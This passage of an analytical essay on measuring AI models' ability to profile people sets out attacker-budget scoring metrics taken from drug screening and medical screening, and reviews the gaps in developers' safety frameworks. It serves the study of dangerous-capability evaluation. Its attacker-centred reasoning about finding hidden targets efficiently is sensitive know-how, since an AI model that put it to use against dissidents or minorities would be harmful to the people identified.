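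For example, suppose two recipients are looking for a condition that 1% of people have. The first correctly identifies 30% of those who have it and wrongly suspects 5% of those who don't. The second correctly identifies 25.1% and wrongly suspects 0.1%. Subtracting the wrongly suspected percentage from the correctly identified one gives both recipients a corrected score of 25%. But only about 6% of the people the first recipient suspects have the condition, compared with about 72% for the second. An evaluator would need both rates to tell the recipients apart.

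In *InferPriv* the recipient always has to guess. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, let models answer "unknown". They collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked models to infer seven attributes of whoever had made each video. They report accuracy only for the videos on which a model gave an answer, with the abstention rate beside it. Multiplying accuracy by the share of videos answered gives the share of all videos that a model got right. For occupation, chosen from 22 options, the results look like this:

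| Who guessed | Accuracy when answering | Share answered | Right, out of all videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled frames | 68.3% | 43.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, full video | 46.4% | 30.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus, full video | 34.8% | 91.7% | 31.9% |
| Human evaluators | 29.9% | 100% | 29.9% |

Gemini's answers about occupation were about twice as likely to be correct as Qwen-VL-Plus's. But Qwen-VL-Plus answered far more often, so over 508 videos it would have given about 12 more right answers than Gemini and about 234 more wrong ones. Which model is more dangerous depends on how much a wrong answer harms the attacker.

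The table also weakens the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the models' ability is superhuman. The human evaluators could also answer "unknown", but they never did for occupation. They got about as many videos right as Gemini, and nobody knows how accurate they would have been on the 43% they found easiest. The paper's text gives a peak accuracy of 76.86% for occupation, but the highest figure in its results table is 68.29%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful for understanding scoring than for judging what current models can do.

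Letting a model abstain provides a crude confidence score, because it separates the inferences the model is confident enough to give from those it isn't. But it gives an evaluator only one threshold, which the model sets. Zhang and colleagues asked for a probability with each inference, which could have shown how accuracy changes as an attacker becomes more selective, but their main comparison of models leaves those probabilities out.

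They also scored videos one at a time, although the average person contributed almost nine. An attacker with access to someone's account could combine all of their videos or wait for a revealing one. A model that abstains on 70% of videos might therefore still produce an answer about most people.

### What the safety frameworks track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the capabilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or delay a release. The policy took effect two months before the company published its targeting evaluations, and it has no thresholds for profiling or surveillance. It covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and automated research. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy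 and its research on social effects.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three areas of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Manipulation is the closest to inference about people, but its threshold concerns changing what people believe and do, and a model can help find a dissident without doing either. The company says it continues to assess whether to add other areas.

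OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories. Fortune (2025) summarised the framework's concerns as biological weapons, help for hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so the list may change. A separate OpenAI document (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law, but keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

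Profiling hurts people one at a time, but these harms can add up to a severe scale, as they did in the mass internments in Xinjiang. This makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, the argument that profiling should be left out of these frameworks because they are meant for sudden, enormous harms. A framework designed around single disasters may miss harm that accumulates.

None of the three companies sets a numerical threshold for profiling, and they set few for anything else. The numerical tests in Anthropic's policy concern AI research, such as whether models could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the "Critical" level for hacking in words, as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

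Developers have acted even without a threshold. After finding people using Claude for weapons development, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect and block such requests. But these frameworks don't specify how good a model must be at finding people before its developer has to respond.

A threshold stated in words could still be useful if it were based on the right quantity. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels by how much more harm to expect than in a world without generative AI. Its framework has no level for profiling, but one could be defined similarly, by how many more people an attacker could find and harm with the model than without it. Neither an F1 score nor a median error would show whether a model had reached that level, because neither measures how many more people the attacker could find.

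## Scoring the top of a ranked list

Search engine developers and drug companies faced a similar scoring problem long before language models could profile people. In both fields, a useful score has to reflect the part of the ranked list that somebody will act on. Most people look only at the first page of search results. In drug discovery, virtual screening software can rank a million molecules by how likely each one is to bind to a protein involved in a disease, but chemists then test only a few hundred of them.

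### Counting targets among the first k names

Suppose an attacker investigates the k highest-ranked people in a population of N that contains M targets, and h of those k people turn out to be targets. Then

precision at k = h / k,

recall at k = h / M,

enrichment factor at k = (h / k) / (M / N).

The enrichment factor is precision divided by prevalence. The NSA gave an enrichment factor when it reported that its top 100 phones did 46 times better than random.

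If two systems rank the same population and the attacker has the same budget, the same system always scores better on all of these measures, because each is h divided by a fixed number. Precision shows how much checking each target takes, recall is the share of the banned organisation that the attacker would uncover, and the enrichment factor compares the list with names drawn at random.

The enrichment factor can't be larger than N/k or N/M, whichever is smaller, because h can't be larger than k or M. In the running example of 1,000 targets among a million people, the maximum is 1,000 for any list of up to 1,000 names, but only 10 for a list of 100,000. An enrichment factor of 5 is half the maximum on the longer list but a poor result on the shorter one. The review *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* (Maia, Assis and colleagues, 2020) describes a relative enrichment factor, which removes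 this problem by dividing the enrichment factor by its maximum.

None of these measures depends on the order of people within the top k or below it. *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (Truchon and Bayly, 2007) counts this as a weakness of the enrichment factor. It doesn't matter if the attacker will investigate all k people, but it does if the attacker might stop early or the evaluator doesn't know k.

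Drug researchers usually set k as a percentage of the library, often 1%. In a population of a million that would be 10,000 people, far more than most attackers could investigate. The study *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* instead uses the top 100 molecules, whatever the size of the library. A fixed number suits attackers better, since their budgets pay for a certain number of investigations and not for a certain share of the population. (Disease screening often fixes the false positive rate, at 5%, and privacy research sometimes fixes the precision.)

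### A system that is mediocre everywhere and one that knows a few people

System A is the system from the running example, with an AUC of 0.80. System B, also invented, can recognise only members who once left an unmistakable clue, such as an old post naming the organisation. It identifies 100 of the 1,000 targets with certainty and ranks everyone else at random. A random target outranks a random non-target with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, so System B has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

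| People investigated (k) | Targets found by A | Targets found by B | Enrichment, A | Enrichment, B | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.5 | 100 | 55 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 101 | 28 | 101 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 127 | 109 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 463 | 190 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 10 |

On average, an attacker with a budget of 100 investigations finds about 18 times as many targets with System B, which has the worse AUC, as with System A. With a budget of 100,000, the attacker finds more than twice as many with System A. The two systems find the same number at a budget of about 7,600.

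Which system is more dangerous therefore depends on how many people the attacker can pursue. The police academy student described earlier got a report naming 10 people. A list of 10 people drawn from this population would contain 10 targets with System B and about one with System A. An operation that could process 24,412 people, the number the Xinjiang platform flagged in one week, would find about 217 targets with System A and 122 with System B.

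### The early recognition problem

Truchon and Bayly call the need to get good molecules to the very front of the list the "early recognition problem". The AUC handles it badly because it is really a measure of average position. When targets are rare,

AUC ≈ 1 − (average position of a target / N).

The average target is at about position 200,000 out of a million in System A's ranking and about 450,000 in System B's. Moving one target from position 100,001 to position 1 raises the AUC by the same amount as moving another from 600,001 to 500,001. An attacker who can investigate 1,000 people gains a target only from the first change. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) write in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* that late recognitions quickly offset good early ones.

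One response is to use only the left-hand end of the ROC curve. The partial AUC is the area under the curve up to some false positive rate f:

partial AUC = ∫₀^f recall(u) du,

where recall(u) is the recall at the threshold that flags a share u of non-targets. Dividing by f turns this into the average recall over all thresholds at least that strict. With f at 1%, the average is 7.8% for System A and 10.5% for System B. With f at 10%, it is about 30% for A and 14.5% for B.

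When the false positive rate reaches 1%, System A has overtaken System B, with a recall of 12.8% against 10.9%. System B still has the higher partial AUC up to that rate, because the average includes the shorter lists on which System B was ahead. Partial AUC is therefore a reasonable measure for an attacker whose budget is uncertain but has a known upper limit. However, it does not account for how rare targets are. In this population, a false positive rate of 1% means flagging 9,990 people who are not targets.

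Truchon and Bayly proposed a different measure, the Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, or BEDROC. It covers the whole list but gives each target a weight that shrinks exponentially with its position. If target i is at position rᵢ, the total weight is

W = Σ e^(−α rᵢ / N),

and BEDROC rescales W so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1:

BEDROC = (W − W_worst) / (W_best − W_worst).

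The evaluator chooses α, and a larger value puts more of the weight near the top. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* (Fechner, Jahn and colleagues, 2010) reports how much of the list accounts for 80% of the score at a given α. This is the first 1.6% at α = 100 and the first 5% at α = 32.2. At α = 20, a common choice in drug discovery, it is about the first 8%.

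For a million people those percentages are still long lists, and the choice of α reverses the comparison between the two systems:

| α | People who account for about 80% of the score | BEDROC, A | BEDROC, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | First 80,000 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 100 | First 16,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | First 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

An evaluator who copied the usual α of 20 from drug discovery would conclude that System A was clearly more dangerous, even if every realistic attacker could follow up only a few hundred people. Choosing α amounts to assuming a follow-up budget, but a reader can't easily tell which budget from a score like 0.28. Reporting "28 targets in the first 1,000 names" also assumes a budget, but one the reader can see.

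All of these measures also use only the order of the list, not the scores. *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening* (Empereur-mot, Guillemain and colleagues, 2015) shows why that can matter. Molecules that bind to a particular protein were 24 times as common near the top of the list produced by one program, ICM, as in the whole set. But when the researchers fitted a model to predict from ICM's scores whether a molecule would bind, the scores explained almost nothing. An attacker with a system like this could work down the list from the top but could not use the scores to decide where to stop.

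### When the AUC is good enough

Some drug researchers think the simpler measure, AUC, is sufficient. Maia and colleagues attribute this view to Anthony Nicholls, a molecular modelling specialist, who found that AUC and BEDROC are correlated in virtual screening. A blog post, *Do BEDROC results correlate with AUC* (2016), objects that Nicholls "doesn't quite say that" AUC is enough, but accepts that the two are correlated. The correlation is strong in the data Nicholls plotted (R² = 0.901), though that figure comes from averaged results.

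The post then tests whether the two measures rank competing methods in the same order, which matters to anyone choosing a method. It ranks 28 methods on 88 proteins, with 50 repetitions for each protein, once by AUC and once by BEDROC with α at 20. The median rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.713, where 1 would mean identical orders. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of that size means the two measures rank about one in four pairs of methods in opposite orders.

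Both findings can be true. Measures will correlate strongly across a collection that includes very good and very bad methods, because the bad ones do badly on every measure. For example, *Computational evaluation and benchmark study* (Khachatryan, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well software could pick out molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein, using eight versions of the protein's structure. AUC, BEDROC and the enrichment factor agreed on the worst structures but differed slightly on the order of the best.

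The AUC correctly ranks systems by their performance at the top of the list when their ROC curves don't cross. This is the case, for example, if every system's scores form two normal distributions of equal width, as System A's do, and the systems differ only in how far apart the two distributions are. A system of this type with an AUC of 0.85 would put about 51 targets in its top 1,000, compared with 28 for System A, and would be ahead at every other budget too.

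Real curves do cross. For the same protein on which ICM's scores proved so uninformative, Empereur-mot and colleagues compared it with two other programs:

| Program | AUC | Enrichment in the top 2% | Partial AUC up to 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autodock Vina | 0.944 | 26.5 | 0.330 |
| Surflex-dock | 0.907 | 16.8 | 0.167 |
| ICM | 0.812 | 24.1 | 0.342 |

ICM has a clearly lower AUC than Surflex-dock and Autodock Vina. But in the top 2% of the list, it performs far better than Surflex-dock and similarly to Autodock Vina, and it has the highest partial AUC of the three.

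Language models that infer things from text may resemble System B more than System A. In Anthropic's location test, most of the users whose homes a model located to within 1 km had revealed their location by naming a place. If a few people leave clues like that and the rest reveal almost nothing, the ROC curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. An average over the whole curve will then understate the danger to the people who are easiest to find.

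### Moving a result from the test to the population

Evaluators rarely have a test set in which only one person in 1,000 is a target, because they would need a huge number of non-targets to go with even a modest number of targets. Suppose they test System A on 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are targets. The system itself is unchanged, and they flag the same share of people, the top 0.1%. The expected results look very different:

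| Measure | Population, 0.1% targets | Test set, 10% targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| Precision | 2.8% | 84% |
| Recall | 2.8% | 0.84% |
| Enrichment factor | 28 | 8.4 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average recall up to a 1% false positive rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| BEDROC, α = 20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

AUC and partial AUC stay the same because they combine two rates, one measured only among targets and the other only among non-targets. Precision rises because there are more targets to find. Recall falls because there are more targets but still only ten places. BEDROC changes partly because its zero point is the worst possible ranking, so a random ranking scores above zero. With α at 20, a random ranking gets about 0.05 in the population and 0.12 in the test set. Zhao and colleagues warn that BEDROC values from different sets of molecules can't be compared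 for this kind of reason. In lists of 1,000 molecules, they found that a method had to score above 0.20 to be convincingly better than chance when 5 molecules were active, above 0.14 when 20 were, and above 0.17 when 100 were.

The enrichment factor is the most misleading of these numbers because it seems to be already corrected for prevalence. If 10% of the people in a test are targets, even a perfect list can't be more than 10 times as rich in targets as the test set. System B would reach that limit, with 10 targets in its top 10, and System A would come close with 8.4. An evaluator would conclude that the two systems were nearly equal, but in the population, System B finds more than three times as many targets in the top 1,000.

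Fixed labels for enrichment make this worse. *Prodrug-ML*, a study on predicting which molecules could serve as inactive forms of a drug, cites a scale that labels an enrichment factor of 5 to 20 "significant" and one of 40 or more "extremely high". On the test with 10% targets, even a very dangerous system could score no higher than "significant".

Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, offer a way around the ceiling. By Bayes' rule, the enrichment factor also equals

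(share of targets above the threshold) / (share of the whole population above the threshold).

The Bayes enrichment factor is the share of known targets who score above a threshold, divided by the share of the whole population who do. An evaluator can estimate the two shares from separate samples, so the result does not depend on the ratio of targets to non-targets in the test. For System A, the evaluator could score 1,000 known targets and 10,000 people drawn at random from the population, and set the threshold so that it flags 10 of the random people, or 0.1%. About 28 of the known targets, or 2.8%, would score above it, which gives the correct enrichment factor of 28. Multiplying 28 by an assumed prevalence of 0.1% gives a precision of 2.8%.

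This method also doesn't require testers to confirm that the random people are not targets, which would be difficult if people hide the attribute. A few of the random people will be targets, just as in the population.

The correction makes a practical difference in drug discovery. Brocidiacono and colleagues recalculated earlier results from a standard benchmark with about 61 presumed inactive molecules for each active one. For one of the best models, the median enrichment factor in the top 1% rose only from 21 to 23. In the top 0.1% it rose from 42 to 77, above the old formula's maximum.

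However, a better formula can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Brocidiacono and colleagues built a new benchmark on which most models did little better than chance. They suspect this was partly because the older benchmark took its active and inactive molecules from different databases, so a model could succeed on it by detecting which database a molecule came from. The same could happen in a test on people. If the targets' posts came from an activist forum and everyone else's from a general sample of social media, a system might find the targets by recognising the forum's style.

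The size of the random sample limits how short a list an evaluator can study. A budget of 100 in a population of a million is 0.01%, so the evaluator needs at least 10,000 random people to study a list that short. With exactly 10,000, the threshold would depend on the single highest-ranked person's score.

### How much of the result is luck

Results at the top of the list depend on very few people. If the true recall at a given threshold is θ and the test includes M targets, then the standard error of the measured recall is roughly

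√(θ(1 − θ) / M).

The enrichment factor is recall divided by the share of people flagged, so its standard error is the standard error of recall divided by the same share. *The statistics of virtual screening and lead optimization* (McGann, Nicholls and Enyedy, 2015) checked similar formulas, which need only the measured result and the numbers of active and inactive molecules. The formulas agreed well with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the result varies.

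For System A at the top 0.1%, a test with 1,000 targets gives an enrichment factor of 28 with a standard error of about 5 (95% interval about 18 to 38). With only 100 targets, the standard error is about 16. The smaller test would have a 6% chance of finding no targets above the threshold, which would give an enrichment factor of zero, and a 6% chance of finding six or more, which would give at least 60. Estimating the enrichment factor to within 10% would take about 14,000 known targets.

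The simple formula treats the threshold as fixed, although the evaluator has to estimate it from the same people. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, use a correction that multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by

1 − 2Λ + Λ² r(1 − r) / (π θ(1 − θ)),

where r is the share of people flagged, π is the prevalence, and Λ is the share of targets among people whose scores are right at the threshold. For System A's top 1,000, Λ is only about 2% and the correction lowers the variance by 2.5%. It would matter more for a system whose list was still rich in targets at the cut-off.

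Which system is better can depend on k, so an evaluator should show results for many values of k. A hit enrichment curve does this by plotting recall against the share of people flagged. If the evaluator draws an ordinary 95% interval at each of 25 points, the chance that at least one misses the true value is well above 5%. A confidence band is wider, so that it contains the whole true curve 95% of the time.

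Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend sup-t bands. A computer simulates many curves with the estimated pattern of errors and records each one's largest distance from the estimate, in standard errors. The distance that 95% of the simulated curves stay within sets the width of the band. Ash and Hughes-Oliver also add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data before calculating each recall, which keeps the band from being too narrow when the test has found almost nobody. In simulations with five kinds of score distribution, these bands covered the true curve about as often as they should, and they were narrower than bands that only corrected for the number of points.

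When two systems score the same people, their errors are usually related, since a target who is hard for one system to find is often hard for the other. Ash and Hughes-Oliver take this into account when comparing systems, which makes real differences easier to detect. Their worked example has 85 active molecules among about 3,200 and compares the program ICM with a method that combines ICM's scores with another program's:

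| Molecules tested | Lead of the combined method in recall | Standard error | Significant after correcting for multiple tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 1.4 | No |
| 32 | 8.2 points | 4.0 | No |
| 321 | 30.6 points | 5.4 | Yes |

The difference of 1.2 points corresponds to a single molecule. With α at 20, BEDROC gave the combined method 0.743 and ICM 0.447. According to Ash and Hughes-Oliver, most of that gap came from around the 321-molecule mark, or the top 10%, which is much further down the list than screening studies normally go, so the gap is weaker evidence of a win at the top than it looks.

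Zhao and colleagues found in simulations that this trade-off is general and called it a "seesaw effect". The more a measure concentrates on the top of the list, the less likely it is to detect a real difference there, because it depends on fewer targets. A cleverer measure can't avoid this, but an evaluator can include more targets, or accept a wide interval and report it.

The purpose of the test determines which end of that interval matters more. Brocidiacono and colleagues advise drug researchers to look at the lower end, which is the worst performance they should expect from a model. Someone testing for a dangerous capability needs the upper end, which shows how much help an attacker might get. Suppose a test with 100 known targets finds none of them above the 0.1% threshold. The estimated enrichment factor is zero, but the result is consistent with a true recall of up to about 3%, or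 an enrichment factor of up to about 30, so the test would not have ruled out System A.

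## What disease screening says about weak predictors

Health services that screen whole populations have much the same problem as an attacker with a ranked list. Few of the people they test have the disease, the scores of affected and unaffected people overlap, and clinics can follow up only some of the people a test flags. System A falls well short of epidemiologists' strict standards for such tests, even though its top 1,000 names contain 28 times as many targets as chance would give.

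### How medicine scores a screening test

In screening, a health service tests people without symptoms to find those at high enough risk to benefit from further investigation or treatment. Medicine's name for recall is the detection rate, and one common summary is the detection rate at the cut-off that 5% of unaffected people would pass. Suppose the scores of affected and unaffected people follow normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The cut-off is then 1.645 standard deviations above the unaffected average, and

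detection rate at a 5% false positive rate = Φ(d − 1.645).

System A has a d of 1.19, so its detection rate is Φ(−0.455), or about 32%, compared with 5% for random selection. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, Hingorani (2025) rates a detection rate of 5% as useless, 15% as poor and 80% as good.

Screening researchers often express precision as odds. Odds of 1:19 mean one affected person for every 19 unaffected people, which is a risk of 5%. By Bayes' rule,

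odds given a positive result = background odds × (detection rate / false positive rate).

In the running example, the background odds are 1:999. Dividing System A's detection rate of 32.5% by its false positive rate of 5% gives 6.5, so the odds that a flagged person is a target are 6.5:999, or about 1:154. In a population of one million, the list of flagged people would contain about 325 targets and 49,950 other people.

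Neither measure shows whether screening does any good. Rembold (1998), in *Number needed to screen*, proposed counting how many people a programme has to screen, over a given period, to prevent one death or other bad outcome:

number needed to screen = 1 / (risk without screening − risk with screening).

In Rembold's example, screening cuts deaths from a disease by a fifth. If the disease would otherwise kill 5% of people, screening lowers the risk to 4%, so the programme must screen 100 people (1/0.01) to prevent one death. If the disease would otherwise kill 0.05%, the programme must screen 10,000.

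The result also depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, followed 2.5 million women for up to 33 years and estimated that 118 to 136 women have to attend screening to prevent one death from breast cancer. Rembold's figure for women in their fifties was 2,451, but it covered only five years.

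Some researchers also use "number needed to screen" to mean the number of people screened per new case found, which is closer to what an attacker wants to know. In *The Evonik-Mainz Eye Care-Study (EMECS)*, experts assessed 4,167 people for glaucoma, an eye disease, and identified 13 probable cases, six of which doctors had already diagnosed. Seven cases were new, so the number needed to screen was 4,167/7, or 595. When the definition included anyone suspected of having glaucoma, the number fell to about 41.

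This measure makes System A look much less useful to an attacker than it is, because it counts everyone the system scores, about 36,000 people for each target in its top 1,000. Scoring takes an attacker with an AI system little effort. Investigating people takes much more, but the attacker investigates only about 36 of them per target. An eye clinic can't separate the two steps so neatly, since it has to examine all 595 people to find its one new case.

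### Why a strong risk factor can be a poor test

Wald, Hackshaw and Frost argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999 that a risk factor has to be very strongly associated with a disease to make a worthwhile screening test. In their central example, quoted by Noble and Bourret (2026) in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*, the odds of disease are 200 times as high in the fifth of people with the highest values of a risk factor as in the fifth with the lowest. Even with this extraordinarily strong association, screening for the factor would detect no more than about 56% of cases at a 5% false positive rate.

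For the top fifth to contain 200 times as many affected people as the bottom fifth, the two curves must be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. About 83% of affected people then fall in the top fifth and only 0.4% in the bottom fifth. But the top fifth also contains a fifth of everyone unaffected. Affected people are only about four times as common there as in the whole population. Most of the 200-fold difference comes from how rare affected people are in the bottom fifth, which doesn't help in deciding whom to follow up in the top fifth.

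More ordinary associations classify people much less accurately. According to *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004), a marker with an odds ratio of 3 classifies people very poorly. The odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among affected people divided by the odds among unaffected people. If 10% of unaffected people test positive, an odds ratio of 3 means only 25% of affected people do.

An evaluator could make the same mistake by reporting that the people an AI system ranks highest are 200 times as likely to be targets as the people it ranks lowest. This comparison is misleading because attackers don't choose between the top and the bottom of a list. The enrichment factor avoids the problem by comparing the top with the whole population.

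### What happened with genetic risk scores

Polygenic risk scores are the best-documented weak predictors in medicine. They estimate a person's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Researchers have published thousands of them, companies sell them, and England's ten-year health plan includes them.

In *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (2023), Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues analysed 926 scores for 310 diseases. The original studies mostly reported odds ratios or AUCs, so Hingorani and colleagues converted these into detection rates using normal curves of equal width. The median detection rate was 11% at a 5% false positive rate, and the middle half of the results ranged from 8% to 18%.

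The median was 8% for scores whose original studies had reported a hazard ratio (which compares how quickly people develop a disease) and 19% for those reported with a C index, a measure related to the AUC. The gap doesn't prove that the conversion is wrong, because these are different sets of scores. It does leave some doubt about 11% as the typical value, but even 19% would be far below 80%.

For coronary artery disease, the median detection rate was 12%. Among 10,000 people aged 50, about 500 would develop the disease within ten years. The test would flag 60 of them, along with 475 of the 9,500 who would not develop it. A positive result raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1:8, or the risk from 5% to about 11%. For breast cancer, a positive result raises the odds from 1:41 to 1:21.

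Hingorani and colleagues also show that comparing the extremes can make the same coronary scores look impressive. The odds of disease were 13 times as high in the top 1% of scores as in the bottom 1%, but people in the top 1% were only about three times as likely to be affected as the average person in the general population.

Hingorani's 2025 reassessment found little improvement. A coronary score published in 2023, based on data from more than 269,000 patients, had a detection rate of 14%, compared with 11% for its 2018 predecessor. Adding a genetic score to ordinary risk factors such as age and blood pressure also helped little. In one dataset, it raised the detection rate from 60% to 61% and lowered the false positive rate from 24% to 23%. If everyone above the cut-off took statins, doctors would have to genotype 5,882 people to prevent one additional heart attack or stroke.

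Scores that perform equally well on groups can also rank the same person very differently. Hingorani describes work by Abramowitz and colleagues, who tested 46 coronary scores on 170,000 people. The detection rates all fell between 6% and 10%, but the same person could be near the top of the ranking on one score and near the bottom on another. Such a result is of little use to a patient. The disagreement matters much less to an attacker who would accept any targets, because two weak systems can each return a list that is better than random while naming mostly different people. So if two models give contradictory results about individuals, an evaluator can't conclude that neither is useful.

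Defenders of the scores say critics are judging them by the wrong standard. Gilean McVean, co-founder and president of Genomics plc, which sells polygenic scores, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on polygenic risk scores and their performance* that the scores "provide risk information ahead of screening and early diagnosis" and should not be judged as diagnostic tests. The argument doesn't depend on McVean's commercial interest. A score that can't diagnose anyone might still help decide who should get a better test, or get it sooner.

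Some trial evidence now supports this reply. BARCODE1 used a polygenic score in screening for prostate cancer, and in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the BARCODE1 trial*, Michael Inouye of Cambridge called it the strongest evidence so far that such a score is useful for that purpose. PHG Foundation's *The polygenic score paradox* cites MI-GENES, a study in which doctors told patients at intermediate risk of heart disease their genetic scores. After ten years, those patients were more likely to have started statins and had fewer heart attacks and strokes. Some of that benefit may have come from persuading patients to take statins, in which case it is weak evidence that the score identified the right people.

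Critics such as Sud (2026) still objected to diagnostic pathways "without demonstrable patient benefit". Hingorani also points out that a simpler rule often works as well. Among women in their forties, offering mammograms to the fifth with the highest genetic risk would find about as many cancers as offering them to the oldest fifth, which requires no genetic testing.

### A poor test still beats chance

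An AI system that separated targets from other people only as well as a typical polygenic score separates patients from healthy people would still be of some use to an attacker. A detection rate of 11% corresponds to curves about 0.42 standard deviations apart, and

AUC = Φ(0.42 / √2) ≈ 0.62.

If the attacker raises the cut-off to 3.09 standard deviations above the non-target average, only 0.1% of non-targets pass it. The share of targets who pass is Φ(0.42 − 3.09), or about 0.38%, so targets are nearly four times as likely as non-targets to be on the list. In the population of one million, the first 1,000 names would include about four targets, compared with one in a random selection. The attacker would investigate about 265 people for each target instead of 1,000.

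A fourfold improvement is modest, and simpler methods might match it, but it still saves an investigator nearly three-quarters of the work. Hingorani's description of this level of performance in screening, "not useful", would therefore be wrong for this tool.

Ranking systems by their detection rate at a 5% false positive rate can also give the wrong order of usefulness to an attacker. System B, from the previous section, identifies 100 of the 1,000 targets with certainty and ranks everyone else at random.

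| System | Detection rate at 5% false positives | AUC | Targets in first 100 | Targets in first 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 5% | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1 |
| As good as a typical polygenic score | 11% | 0.62 | 0.5 | 4 |
| System B | 14.5% | 0.55 | 100 | 101 |
| System A | 32% | 0.80 | 5.5 | 28 |
| "Good" by Hingorani's standard | 80% | 0.96 | 67 | about 250 |

System B is a poor test by Hingorani's scale, but its first 100 names are all targets, compared with only 67 of the "good" test's first 100. A 5% false positive rate means flagging about 50,000 people in this population, and the people System B identifies with certainty are a tiny part of a list that long.

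A polygenic score adds up many small effects, so it tends to follow a normal curve, unlike System B's results. Hingorani and colleagues found that these scores have roughly the same spread in affected and unaffected people, which justifies their conversion. The fourfold figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for such predictors, but not for a language model whose results look more like System B's.

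An attacker can also combine weak predictors. Suppose clues such as a person's dialect, posting times and choice of friends each separated targets from other people by 0.42 standard deviations, and their errors were independent. The combined separation would grow with the square root of the number of clues, so eight would be about as good as System A (0.42 × √8 ≈ 1.19). Real clues overlap, so eight would give less than that. An evaluator who tested each clue separately could dismiss all eight as poor and miss how well they predict together.

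### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Screening programmes and attackers both have limited capacity to look for rare cases, so the same formulas apply to both. Their goals differ, and medicine's own goals vary with the disease and its treatment. According to *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, doctors prioritise high sensitivity and accept more false alarms when a disease is severe, highly contagious and needs immediate action. When treatment can wait or has serious side effects, they prefer certainty and accept more missed cases.

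Hingorani's argument against polygenic scores rests largely on the cases they miss. When risk rises smoothly with a score, most cases come from the large number of people near the average. Only 7% of the people who will develop coronary disease have scores in the top 2.5%. Since statins are cheap and fairly safe, Hingorani and colleagues would rather offer them widely than search for the few people at highest risk.

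By their figures, treating the 26,445 people above a risk cut-off in a population of 100,000 would prevent 974 heart attacks and strokes, assuming everyone took the pills. Treating all 100,000 would prevent 1,600. The targeted programme prevents one event for every 27 people treated, compared with about one for every 62 in the universal programme. A health service with plenty of cheap pills should choose the universal programme. Somebody who could treat only 26,000 people would prevent far more events by choosing them from those above the cut-off than by choosing them at random.

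Most attackers can't investigate everybody, so they have to choose targets. Hingorani and colleagues accept that finding a small group at very high risk might be justified if the intervention is "costly, resource limited, or has substantial harms". This exception in medicine is the normal case for attackers, because investigating, recruiting or arresting people is usually costly and limited by staff. Harm to the people involved would make a doctor more careful, but it may be what the attacker wants.

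In their hypothetical breast cancer example, doctors use a polygenic score to choose which of 100,000 women aged 40 to send for a mammogram. They invite the 2,570 women with the highest scores, 108 of whom will develop breast cancer. Mammography, as a confirmatory check, finds 81 of the 108. Another 1,430 women who will develop the disease are not invited.

Hingorani and colleagues reasonably count this programme as a failure, since it misses about 95% of cases. But it finds one cancer for about every 32 mammograms, compared with about every 87 if women were invited at random. An attacker with a similarly weak predictor would find nearly three times as many targets as by random selection for the same effort, and would not have to explain anything to the other 1,430 people selected.

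For some attackers, however, missed cases do matter. Like a screening programme, a government that wants to arrest every member of an organisation needs to miss as few people as possible. With a detection rate of 11%, it would catch only 110 of the 1,000 members and flag about 50,000 people who don't belong. A government as tolerant of error as the one in Xinjiang might go ahead anyway.

### What screening programmes owe people

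Modern screening programmes follow rules based on criteria the World Health Organization published in 1968. The *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* summarises these criteria as requiring an effective treatment, an acceptable test and accessible follow-up services. *Asian-Pacific clinical practice guidelines on the management of hepatitis B* adds that the benefit should outweigh any physical and psychological harm, and that people should receive adequate information before they take part.

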